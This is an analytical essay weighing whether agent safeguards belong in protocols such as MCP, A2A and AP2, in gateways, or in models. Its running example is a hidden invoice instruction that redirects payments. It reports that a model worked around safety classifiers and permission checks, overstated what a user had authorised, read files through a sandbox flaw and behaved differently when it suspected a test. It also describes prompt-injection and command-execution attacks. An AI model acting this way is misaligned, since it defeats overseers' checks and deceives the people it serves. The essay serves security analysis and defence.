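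Sergev and Meiri, of the security company Akamai, anticipated this shift before the release. In their analysis, the revision reduces session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over somebody's session number, as well as unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication, but developers have to secure stored state themselves. Their colleague Maxim Zavodchik told SecurityWeek that "critical security boundaries are now entirely dependent on how developers implement them". An attacker could, for example, start a resource-intensive operation with a single request and disconnect at once, leaving the server to do the work. SecurityWeek reports that exposure is growing in the servers that companies build on the new version, and expects those companies to carry more of the responsibility.

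Akamai sells protection for such systems, and "entirely" is an overstatement. Where authorisation is in use, every web request must still carry a token, so an outsider without one cannot use a guessed handle. The remaining danger comes from other customers with valid tokens. The revision also made it easier to ask users for confirmation during a call. Supabase, a database company, could not easily do this before because it ran its server without sessions. Its head of product says in the release announcement that the new mechanism lets its tools confirm with the user before, for example, running a query that would delete data.

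Caching creates a similar duty for developers. Servers now MUST label certain results, including lists of tools and the contents of documents exposed as resources, as public or private. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a shared gateway MAY store a public result and serve it to anyone, but it MUST NOT share a private one between users with different authorisation. If a mail server wrongly labelled an invoice public, a gateway serving several firms could give it to the wrong firm without breaking any rule. The server's developer MUST NOT rely on the label alone to control access. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the project's Python development kit marks every result private, with a storage time of zero, unless the developer changes this. This secure default comes from the kit, not the specification.

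Web requests now have to carry the tool's name in a header, a short field in front of the message, so gateway operators can block the payment tool without reading the rest of the message. A server's developer MAY also copy arguments into headers. If the bank's developer did this with the amount, a gateway could enforce a £500 limit from the header alone, though the amount would have to be in whole pence because the rule excludes decimals. The payee's account number would be more useful, but developers SHOULD NOT put sensitive values such as personal data in headers, and a sole trader's account number may well count as sensitive.

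Clients SHOULD log their tool use for audit. The July version also documents trace identifiers that a host, a gateway and a tool server can use to mark their separate records of the same request. This could help with the fragmented records that the Australian Signals Directorate warned about. However, the identifiers are optional, and the logging recommendation does not specify what an entry should contain or how long to keep it.

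### Why the maintainers keep the core thin

The maintainers require so little mostly for reasons of engineering and adoption. The first design principle in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that "Servers should be extremely easy to build", with the host handling the complicated coordination. A timber merchant can then offer its price list to agents without designing a consent screen. The Model Context Protocol proposal to make every request self-contained cites simplicity, scalability and reliability. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that developers previously had to understand and maintain core functions they did not use, so the new version moves more of these into optional extensions.

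Making the host responsible for consent is close to the end-to-end argument, since the host holds the conversation and can ask the user for consent on her own screen. Yet the architecture page only describes the host as the part that "enforces security policies and consent requirements", without a capitalised verb such as MUST. The host therefore has few formal obligations concerning consent, even though it handles more of the consent process than any other party.

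One duty falls more explicitly on deployers. A tool server on the user's own computer may run with the same privileges as the host, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the connection between them "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine a malicious program. Whoever runs such a server with reduced privileges is responsible for enforcing the isolation, though some security researchers dispute this allocation.

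The Model Context Protocol project may later go beyond its thin core. It has a working group on interceptors, which are components that can inspect messages in transit. The project's security group regards interceptors as the primary place to enforce security decisions while an agent is running.

### Agents that deal with other agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for connecting agents, which may belong to different companies. Google released it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. An agent describes itself to other agents with an Agent Card, a file that lists its provider, skills, address and the kinds of login it accepts.

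Version 0.3, from July 2025, allowed the card to carry digital signatures. The provider computes a signature from the card and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's owner signed this exact text. Under version 1.0, providers MAY sign their cards. Suppose the joinery firm's assistant requests the firm's bills from the timber merchant's billing agent. A signature can help show that the agent belongs to the merchant and not to an impostor, but a newly founded company can have a valid signature and still be dishonest.

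A2A is stricter than MCP about authenticating callers. Production systems MUST encrypt their connections, and an agent that receives requests MUST authenticate each one using a method declared in its Agent Card. The receiving agent's policy then determines what the caller may do. A task can pause while the agent waits for more information or another login, but the protocol has no rule about when a person must approve an action.

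The specifications mostly leave content to guidance. The project's sample code comes with a warning to treat everything from an outside agent as untrusted, including its card, because a malicious provider could write a prompt injection into a skill's description. A2A also lets agents work together without revealing their reasoning or tools, so the joinery firm could not inspect how the merchant's agent arrived at a bill. Neither A2A nor MCP has a procedure for contesting the bill.

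### Signed mandates and the eleven invoices

Payment protocols try to supply evidence that a person agreed, which an MCP message lacks. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an extension for use with A2A and MCP. Its central idea is the mandate, a signed document that records what the user authorised.

If the user is present, the merchant signs the exact contents and price of a cart. The user reviews them on a trusted screen and signs with a key held on her device, which produces a Cart Mandate. If she will be away, she signs an Intent Mandate beforehand, which describes in ordinary language what she wants, can name permitted merchants and products, and has an expiry date. A separate Payment Mandate goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card, so that they know an agent took part and whether the user was present.

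AP2's first version covered payment cards and left bank transfers for later, so it would not suit the many small firms that pay their suppliers by transfer. The joinery firm's invoices are still a good test if its suppliers take cards.

In the original attack, a single white line in the eleventh document diverted all eleven payments. If the ten honest suppliers each send a signed cart, the model still follows that line, but it cannot change the payee in their carts without invalidating the signatures. Those ten payments therefore either go to the right companies or fail.

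The thief can sign a cart of his own, but he first needs a merchant account, and the other parties must accept his signature. AP2's designers initially expected those parties to keep curated lists of accepted merchants. These requirements will stop some thieves. If he gets through, the manager sees a plausible company and amount on her screen. If she signs, the protocol has genuine proof that she consented to a fraudulent bill.

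Suppose she signs an Intent Mandate on Friday and goes home. If it says only "Pay this month's invoices", the thief's bill fits the description. The payment should fail if the mandate instead names the firm's ten suppliers, because the thief is not one of them. The protection comes from the firm's list, which AP2 carries to the other parties and makes tamper-evident. AP2 offers less help against the dishonest bookkeeper, or against a supplier whose reminder arrives as a second, properly signed cart.

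Mandates may be most useful after something has gone wrong. AP2 treats them as evidence for whoever decides a dispute. For card payments, that is usually the card network, applying its own rules. Mandates would show the discrepancy if the manager signed for £4,000 and the merchant charged £4,400, but they would also be evidence against her if she signed the thief's cart. A protocol can carry proof of consent, but the value of that proof depends on how well the user understood what she signed.

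The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe also published in September 2025, relies more on limits. The merchant receives a payment token that only it can use, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The payment company can refuse anything outside those limits without interpreting what the user wanted. The merchant remains the seller and handles refunds and disputes through its usual channels. A token for the thief's single bill would limit the firm's loss to the amount of that bill, although someone would still have wrongly approved it.

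The table compares the July 2026 version of MCP, version 1.0 of A2A (including its accompanying guidance), and the first version of AP2. "No rule" means that the protocol leaves the matter to the parties.

| Subject | MCP | A2A | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Optional; strict token checks required once a developer adopts authorisation | Requires authentication as the card declares; signed cards optional | Requires signatures from merchant and user on a cart |
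| Consent | Recommends confirmation by a person | No rule on human approval | Requires a signed mandate |
| Permission limits | Requires access controls on servers; recommends narrow permissions | Requires authorisation checks, under the receiving agent's own policy | Requires exact terms in a cart; limits on merchants and products optional in an Intent Mandate |
| Content checks | Requires servers to sanitise outputs, without defining this; recommends that clients check results | Recommends treating outside content as untrusted | No rule on planted instructions |
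| Logging | Recommends an audit log | Recommends logging | Mandates serve as signed evidence; no general rule on logs |
| Revocation | No rule; recommends short-lived tokens | No rule | Requires expiry dates; no rule on earlier withdrawal |

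## The view that the protocol or network path should enforce safeguards

MCP leaves most checks to the developers who build on it. If 200 projects each have a 95% chance of implementing a check correctly, about ten will fail to do so. A fix in software that all 200 share needs to be implemented correctly only once to protect every project that installs the update.

The argument for enforcing safeguards on the network path is familiar from ordinary software, and it is stronger for agents because an agent open to manipulation cannot reliably enforce its own safeguards. If a thief hides an instruction in white text on an invoice, the instruction reaches the model that would have to recognise the fraud, but not a fixed rule that checks payments on the way to the bank.

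Some supporters of this view want stricter rules in the protocol or in the development kits that its maintainers publish. Others want gateways between agents and everything they contact. The maintainers set the protocol's rules, whereas whoever runs a gateway sets its rules, and that is usually the deployer or a company the deployer pays.

### A command in a settings file

The most public demand for a shared fix is OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, released in April 2026. It concerns MCP's local transport, which a host uses to start a tool server as a program on the same computer. The host takes a command from a settings file, and the development kit passes it to the operating system. OX found that the kit does not check whether the command starts a tool server. If the command starts a different program, the host reports an error, but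 only after that program has run.

This does little harm as long as only the machine's owner can write the settings. OX looked for products in which outsiders could influence them, for example through a web form or planted text that leads a coding agent to edit the file. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms. In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, planted text could trigger the attack without any click from the user. The research led to more than ten entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, rated high or critical.

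OX's figure of 150 million downloads is not a count of installations, since a company's automated systems may download the same package every day. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the maker of an agent gateway, gives the figure's main components as 73 million downloads of MCP's Python kit, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the kit, so installing either one often downloads the kit as well, and some machines are counted twice.

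OX searched Shodan, a search engine for devices on the Internet, and found 7,374 servers that anyone could reach. The figure of 200,000 is an extrapolation from that scan, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

OX asked Anthropic for four changes, which flyingpenguin lists:

- The kits would start only programs that a manifest, a fixed declaration, describes in advance.
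- They would accept only commands on an approved list, which would block high-risk programs by default.
- A developer who wanted to build commands from changing input would have to switch on a "dangerous mode".
- Marketplaces for tool servers would require security manifests signed by developers with a verified identity.

The list in SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* differs slightly and includes a sandbox for commands.

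OX describes its remedy as a protocol-level change, but most of it would alter the kits. A kit can block a dangerous command, which a specification can only forbid. But OX exaggerates when it promises instant protection, because each project would still have to install the new kit. The "dangerous mode" looks like the best of the four proposals because protection would be on by default, and developers who need the flexibility could deliberately turn it off.

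### "Expected" behaviour

Anthropic declined to change the design. According to VentureBeat, the only word it gave on the record was "expected", and it did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment. The rest of its position comes from OX, which contacted the company on 7 January 2026. OX reports that Anthropic described the design as a secure default and considered it the developer's job to clean up untrusted input. If OX quotes Anthropic correctly, "secure default" is an odd description, because the kit has no protection here for a developer to turn off.

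Nine days after OX's first contact, Anthropic revised its security policy to advise caution with the local transport. The researchers said the revision "didn't fix anything". According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had given MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation the month before OX made contact. Changing the protocol was therefore arguably no longer Anthropic's decision alone.

VentureBeat explains the case for the design more fully than Anthropic did. The local transport exists to start programs, and anyone who can edit the settings file already has permission to run commands on that machine. Restricting the commands would either break the transport or move the danger into the program it starts. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy reflects similar reasoning, stating that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run".

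*If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) compares the transport with tools that programmers use every day. Installing a package through npm, a popular source of ready-made code, can run a command that the package's author chose. Opening a project folder in some code editors can do the same. Hirschberg, chief technology officer of a security company, ranks such tools by what has to happen before the file's command runs. He puts MCP in the middle because hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor require approval for each server and then a restart.

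The comparison shows that other tools share MCP's weakness, but it does not show that the weakness is harmless. Hirschberg himself mentions a worm that used the npm feature to spread through more than 795 packages in late 2025. He also points out that all these tools rely on a person to review the file before the software acts on it, whereas an agent can now write the file itself after reading a planted instruction. That undermines the assumption that whoever edits the settings has permission to run commands.

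Hirschberg favors the approach used by direnv, a tool that requires the user to approve the exact contents of a settings file, and to approve them again after any edit. MCP's development kits or hosts could require the same approval without restricting which programs developers start. This seems to answer Anthropic's objection better than a list of approved commands would.

OX's own findings weaken the case for a list of approved commands. The developers of Flowise, a tool for building agents, permitted only certain commands, which is roughly what Anthropic reportedly expects of developers, yet OX got past their filter in a single step. flyingpenguin treats this as proof that leaving safeguards to developers fails. But OX's proposals also included an approved list, and a similar loophole in a shared kit would have affected every product that used it.

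Some developers avoided the failure, and SecurityWeek reports that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX's tests. Carter Rees, an AI executive whom VentureBeat interviewed, argues that a failure found in so many independent products is no longer a developer's mistake. This is the best argument for OX's side, but OX went looking for failures, so its results do not give a failure rate.

By 1 May, the makers of LiteLLM, DocsGPT and Bisheng had released fixes, but VentureBeat found no change to the transport itself. A company that updated LiteLLM and then set up a local server in another product could have the same problem again. The security firm Cantina points out that MCP's guidance treats setting up a local server as a risk that calls for explicit consent and a sandbox. The project's maintainers therefore accept much of OX's description of the danger but disagree with OX about who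 should deal with it. The topics that MCP's Security Interest Group lists for discussion include how hosts can verify the programs they start and how to isolate local servers.

### The NSA and an Internet-Draft

OX's complaint concerned one part of MCP, but in May 2026 the NSA criticised the protocol more generally. It compared MCP with early web protocols because its flexible, underspecified design had spread faster than its security model had developed. Clients and servers have no standard way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, such as whether an employee may only read records or also delete them. A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without further approval.

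The NSA also notes that MCP does not ensure that repeating a request has no further effect (idempotency), so a false error report can still lead to a second payment. A protocol could help by requiring a unique number for each payment, but the bank would still have to recognise a repeated number and refuse the second payment.

The July 2026 revision addressed some of these concerns. It removed the sessions that the NSA had worried were only loosely tied to an identity, but it still has no rule for cancelling a stolen token. The NSA attributes many of the gaps to the protocol's design, but it advised organisations that adopt the protocol to fill them with their own controls. They could build most of these from standard parts such as firewalls, sandboxes and proxies that inspect traffic.

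A month later, Syed (2026) went further in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, writing that MCP's specification "does not define normative security requirements". The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper with no official standing, and it lapsed after the usual six months, on 3 December 2026. Syed, its only author, also makes a scanner for MCP servers and had tested the scanner only on servers built for testing.

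Read literally, the claim is wrong. MCP's rules for tools and tokens contain several capitalised MUSTs, including one that requires servers to validate their inputs. These clauses are in the July 2026 version, which came out after the draft. But the November 2025 version, current when Syed wrote, already had an authorisation specification, and the MCP project's security guidance supplemented it. It would be more accurate to say that no formal requirement obliges a host to obtain consent before an ordinary tool call, or every web server to use authorisation.

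Syed's proposed rules are more specific than MCP's, which leave the method of validation open. The draft requires a server that fetches web pages to check where an address leads when it connects, because the destination may have changed since an earlier check. Specific rules can also become outdated quickly. The draft forbids servers from processing tool calls before the opening handshake is complete, but MCP removed that handshake within two months.

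The draft also describes an attack that crosses from one protocol to another. Planted text leads an agent to use an internal service through MCP. The agent then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which negotiates with an outside company under the first agent's identity. Each protocol's checks would cover only part of this chain. A gateway could cover more of it if every message passed through one.

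### A gateway beside every agent

In August 2026, Tran and colleagues at the University of Chicago proposed a design for such gateways. It borrows from Ethane, a 2007 network design in which a central controller set policy for a whole company and simple switches applied it.

A company first writes its policies on a central server, called the control plane. Some policies are fixed, such as which tools an agent may use, while others depend on circumstances, such as how an agent may use customers' personal data. The server sends the policies to a gateway beside each agent and takes no part in individual decisions. Agents cannot alter the server, so an agent that has read a planted instruction cannot rewrite the policies.

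Agents start with no outside access. For each task, they receive narrow permissions for a specific destination, kind of data and purpose, which the company can withdraw. Every tool call, file access and message to another agent goes to the gateway, which sorts it by type, sensitivity and risk. Ordinary software applies fixed rules to the clear cases. The rest go to a second engine, which assesses them based on the user's aim, the current task and the agent's recent actions. Following the decision, the gateway allows the request, refuses it, alters it (for example, by removing personal data) or refers it to a person, and keeps a record.

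For personal data, Tran and colleagues rely on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow only in ways that suit its setting. Its norms specify the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. An agent might properly give medical details to a health service but not to a restaurant's booking system. Tran and colleagues want software to check every step against these norms, but they leave open how to write policies precise enough for this.

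At the joinery firm, the gateway could enforce the rule against large payments to unfamiliar accounts and stop the payments to the thief. It would do less about the bookkeeper who pays his own company, because his well-formed request would not show that he owns the payee. More generally, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules alone can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from giving an approved one too much information.

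The second engine is supposed to supply the missing knowledge of purpose, but it gets some of that knowledge from the agent. Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent provides to get approval for a forbidden action. A gateway could avoid this by taking the office manager's request directly from the host's screen, before any invoice reaches the model. Even then, the gateway could not determine from "Pay this month's invoices" which invoices were genuine.

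Tran and colleagues also say the end-to-end argument supports their side, because an agent that can be manipulated is an unreliable endpoint. They reject the argument's popular summary, "keep the network dumb", and ask instead whether the endpoint can do the whole job. They hold that the agent cannot, and that central control "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere".

Their own list of limitations contradicts this. The gateway has no control over data once it leaves the company, so outside services need safeguards too. It also checks only what agents send, so the thief's invoice would reach the model intact. Filtering the invoice on arrival would require help from senders, such as labels that the gateway could verify, and a thief has good reason to omit or fake them. The gateway is still worth having because it can do part of the job that the agent cannot do for itself, but the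 end-to-end argument does not show that it can do that part completely.

Tran and colleagues present the design as a starting point for research and do not report testing it. They expect particular difficulty with agents that create other agents or find new tools while running, because a company cannot write fixed rules for connections it has not foreseen.

### Who pays for the gateway, and who controls it

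Checking every request takes time and money, and judging a request's purpose takes more of both than applying a fixed rule. Tran and colleagues would therefore reserve the second engine for risky requests, but the gateway must first identify the risky ones. If a protocol required such checks everywhere, a free weather service would have to spend time and money on checks that make sense only for a service like a bank.

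The Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*, from April 2026, points to a compromise. Its working group wants to standardise how companies attach checks to agents but leave the checks themselves to whoever runs them. An interceptor would either pass or fail a message, or change its contents. Many gateways are now incompatible with one another, so a company with five agent systems and four checking tools might need twenty separate connections. A common interface would reduce this to nine.

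Large companies have the most obvious need for this, and the group's leaders come from Bloomberg, Saxo Bank and the retailer Nordstrom. Kurt Degiorgio, a group leader from Bloomberg, argues for a standard based on the company's experience running interceptors in a regulated financial business. The proposal is still a draft, though WorkOS, a software vendor, reports that production systems already use it. A firm of eight people would benefit mainly if its software vendor attached the checks and chose sensible rules.

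A gateway's failure can also affect every agent behind it. LiteLLM, in which OX found a critical flaw, is a gateway that companies use to reach models from different developers. An attacker who takes over such a gateway may obtain every agent's credentials and messages. If the gateway stops working, the company must either halt its agents or let them run unchecked. A mistake in a central policy can spread to every agent within minutes.

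Whoever writes that policy also decides which services agents may use. Inside one company, that is a normal management decision. If a gateway vendor made the same decision for thousands of customers, it could shut a small toolmaker out of much of the market. OX's proposal for signed manifests raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide which developers count as verified.

The Chicago design avoids some of this by giving each company its own control plane, which confines a bad rule to the company that wrote it. But each company then has to write its own policies correctly, so the design loses much of the advantage of a single fix that protects everyone.

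## The view that the model should carry the safeguards

A model developer can improve many agents with one fix, whereas gateway policies are written separately. A few developers supply the models used in a great many agents. When one of them releases a model that is harder to deceive, every customer who switches to it benefits, including a joinery firm with no security staff. Every agent has a model, including agents with no gateway, a careless deployer and a payment tool that accepts every request.

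*Regulating AI Agents* would have developers block prohibited content upstream. Such content fits the argument for putting safeguards in the model, because no customer has a legitimate use for it and the developer can refuse it without knowing who is asking.

The model also has an advantage over a gateway or a bank because it has both the manager's request and the invoice. This advantage is largest for agents that use websites through a browser. These agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds that security rules at that level are difficult to write and brittle. Ordinary software can't easily distinguish a click that sends £20,000 from one that closes an advertisement, but the model can use the rest of the page to interpret the click.

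Model developers also have more money and expertise than almost anyone else in the chain. According to VentureBeat, more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours attacking OpenAI's GPT-5, a scale of testing that a firm of eight people could not commission.

Finally, a capable model can get around safeguards that other parties have built. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task. In an outside partner's test, the model also exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Safeguards outside the model are therefore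 more dependable if training has made the model less inclined to get around them.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, which is called an instruction hierarchy. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the application builder's standing instructions highest, followed by the user's messages and then text from tools and web pages. They wrote examples in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, and trained the model to answer as if the lower one were absent. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. The trained model resisted attacks better, including some kinds it had not been trained on.

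Ignoring every outside instruction is too crude a rule for many agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a tool's documentation, which is useful only if it affects what the agent does. Similarly, a legitimate invoice may include a request to quote a reference number with the payment, and the office manager would want her assistant to comply.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document that the company uses in training, handles this more flexibly. It gives authority to instructions from Claude's principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions in anything else that enters a conversation, such as tool results, documents and search results, as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply follow them, but should take their presence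 into account when working out what its principals want. It may reasonably trust the output of an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of an unreliable website. The same rule covers teams of agents, so when one copy of Claude delegates work to others, it should treat their replies as information, not orders.

On this approach, Claude uses the reference number to carry out the manager's request. It also treats the line in white text about a new payment service as information, and the sensible response is to tell her that one of her invoices contains a hidden message about where to send money.

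The weakness is that a model learns the ranking as a tendency, and nothing in the model enforces it. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), object that an attacker can simply claim priority. This slightly overstates the problem, because a host can label the source of each piece of text with special symbols and strip those symbols from anything that arrives from outside, so an attacker can't forge the label in an invoice. But whether the model acts on the label still depends on its training.

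### Practice attacks and classifiers

A second method is to attack the model during development and train it on the results. OpenAI found that human testers could not keep pace with this work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models before wide release. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing with each other. OpenAI also reports that its latest models scored so well on the usual robustness tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. This training presumably helps most against attacks that resemble those the attacking model invents, and human attackers may use different ones.

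Developers also run classifiers alongside the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers that look for attacks in the model's input, output and activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). Some developers use other programs to check the model's written reasoning for signs that planted text has influenced it.

A classifier can be very accurate against an attack its makers know about. In July 2026, Anthropic added one to Claude Fable 5 to stop a particular jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure is weak evidence of how well it would block techniques nobody has found yet.

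Classifiers can also interfere with harmless work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a query touches on certain dangerous topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the affected requests were harmless. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) calculates that the later Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

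According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 succeeded against the older fallback model. Switching to that model was a safeguard against dangerous requests, but it seems to have made the agent easier to hijack by handing some of its work to a model with weaker defences.

### What the tests found

Anthropic measures a model's resistance to prompt injection by how often an attacker gets the model to follow a planted instruction. It tests this while the model writes code, calls tools, operates a computer through its screen and uses a browser.

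The results improved quickly during 2026. *The Prompt Injection Problem* (manveerc) reports that in February, automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as it operated a computer succeeded 8% of the time on the first try and 50% of the time with unlimited tries, even with every safeguard on. In June, Digital Applied (2026) cited Anthropic's system card for an attack success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. That test was fairly demanding because the attacker adapted its approach and had 200 attempts at each scenario.

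The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, a security firm, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

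The zero success rate is less conclusive than it sounds. Anthropic selected the 129 scenarios, so they were not a random sample of what browser agents encounter. Even if they had been, finding no successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

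It is even harder for a deployer to compare different developers' models on their resistance to injection. Early in 2026, VentureBeat found that neither OpenAI nor Google published injection success rates for each kind of work or showed how those rates rose with repeated attempts. Google's Gemini 3 documentation described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, for which investigators examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, they found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far,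 or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. The audit covered general conduct, so it does not show that the injection results are too favourable, but it is a reason to want evidence from real use as well.

### A thousand tries

Suppose an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time and each try is independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is then 1 − 0.995^*n*, which is about 50% for 139 tries and 99.3% for a thousand.

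Making the model ten times as resistant, so that an attack succeeds 0.05% of the time, reduces the chance that at least one of a thousand tries succeeds to about 39%. But ten thousand tries bring it back to 99.3%, and emails cost almost nothing to send. If the 15 attempts in the Gray Swan results were independent, the 2.0% success rate corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt, and at least one of a thousand attempts would succeed about 74% of the time. The equivalent figure for Opus 4.8 is about 98%.

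However, the Sonnet 4.6 figures show that real attempts are not independent. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one in fifty would succeed more than 98% of the time, and with unlimited attempts success would be practically certain. The measured rate levelled off at 50%, so in about half the cases the attacker tried repeatedly and failed every time. This is encouraging for model-level safeguards because it suggests that some tasks are much safer than the average rate implies.

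The lack of independence is a problem when many firms use the same model. Anthropic itself warns that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. If the email has a 0.5% chance of working on each agent and the outcomes are independent, it would hijack about five agents. If it works on either every agent or none, there is a 0.5% chance that it hijacks all thousand and a 99.5% chance that it does no harm. The average is five in both cases, unless the attacker can test the email beforehand.

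Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, identifies the same weakness in model safety generally. A model concentrates many people's judgement in one set of weights, the numbers that training produces. A flaw in the training data or the written principles therefore reaches every deployment at once, unless something downstream catches it. Engineers call this common-mode failure, and it is the drawback of relying on a single upstream fix.

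These numbers show that a low attack success rate is valuable but not sufficient. A model that resists 99.5% of attacks spares its users a great deal of harm, especially if an attacker gets only a few tries before somebody notices. But when a payment is irreversible, the remaining 0.5% is too high a risk to accept without another safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents model developers, agrees and advises against relying on detection alone. It recommends limits outside the model's reasoning, such as sandboxes and designs that keep data separate from commands.

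### "AI safety is not a model property"

A deeper objection is that many harms would remain even if a model followed its training perfectly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised this objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people use it.

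Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into visiting a harmful website. The text may be identical to an ordinary marketing message, because the harm comes from the page it links to. A model that writes the email has no access to that page and cannot tell who will send the message or why. A developer could train the model to refuse all such requests, but it would then refuse honest marketers too. An attacker can always withhold the context that would reveal the purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit elsewhere, for example in email filters, which can examine the link. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

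Anthropic's tests of malicious requests fit this argument reasonably well. The company gave its coding agent 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, ten times each, without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 helped with more of the permitted requests (99.7%) but refused fewer of the malicious ones (83.6%). In a later Anthropic comparison, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often. One would expect this trade-off if attackers and security testers ask for much the same thing. The pattern is not fixed, though, since Opus 5 refused more harmful tasks (93.75%) than Mythos 5.1 (85.71%) when the agents operated a computer instead.

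Defenders of putting safeguards in the model can reply that agents have far more context than the chatbots of 2024. An agent with access to a mailbox might find that the "marketing campaign" impersonates a bank. This reply holds when the deployer is honest and the context is genuine, but not when a criminal deploys the agent and so controls everything the model receives. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A model that accepted fewer such claims would refuse more impostors, but also more people who really had permission.

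A better reply is that the developer can obtain context that the model lacks. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone and reserves Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for people and organisations it has vetted. The weights are identical, so the difference in safety comes entirely from the users and the system around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the model as a component still holds, but the developer carries the safeguard. Their argument is much stronger against relying on trained refusals than against giving duties to the company that trained the model.

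Their objection is also weaker against prompt injection than against misuse. In the invoice case, the manager is honest and the model's input already contains much of the relevant context, namely her request and the fact that the instruction to redirect every payment came from a supplier's document. No agent should obey that instruction, whether it works for a joinery firm or a hospital. Some outside context still matters, because suppliers do sometimes change banks. A well-trained model can stop and ask whether this one has, but only the firm's records or a phone call can settle it.

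The evidence is mixed on whether the model can guard against plain error. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Its good performance in one office was poor evidence of how it would do in another. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise once agents are in use.

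Better training does, however, reduce such mistakes at the source. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. A mail server can't determine which Mike the user meant, and a bank can't tell that a reminder refers to an invoice the firm has already paid. The model may have both the reminder and the invoice in its context, and a more careful model would recognize that they describe the same debt.

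## The view that tools and the services behind them should set the limits

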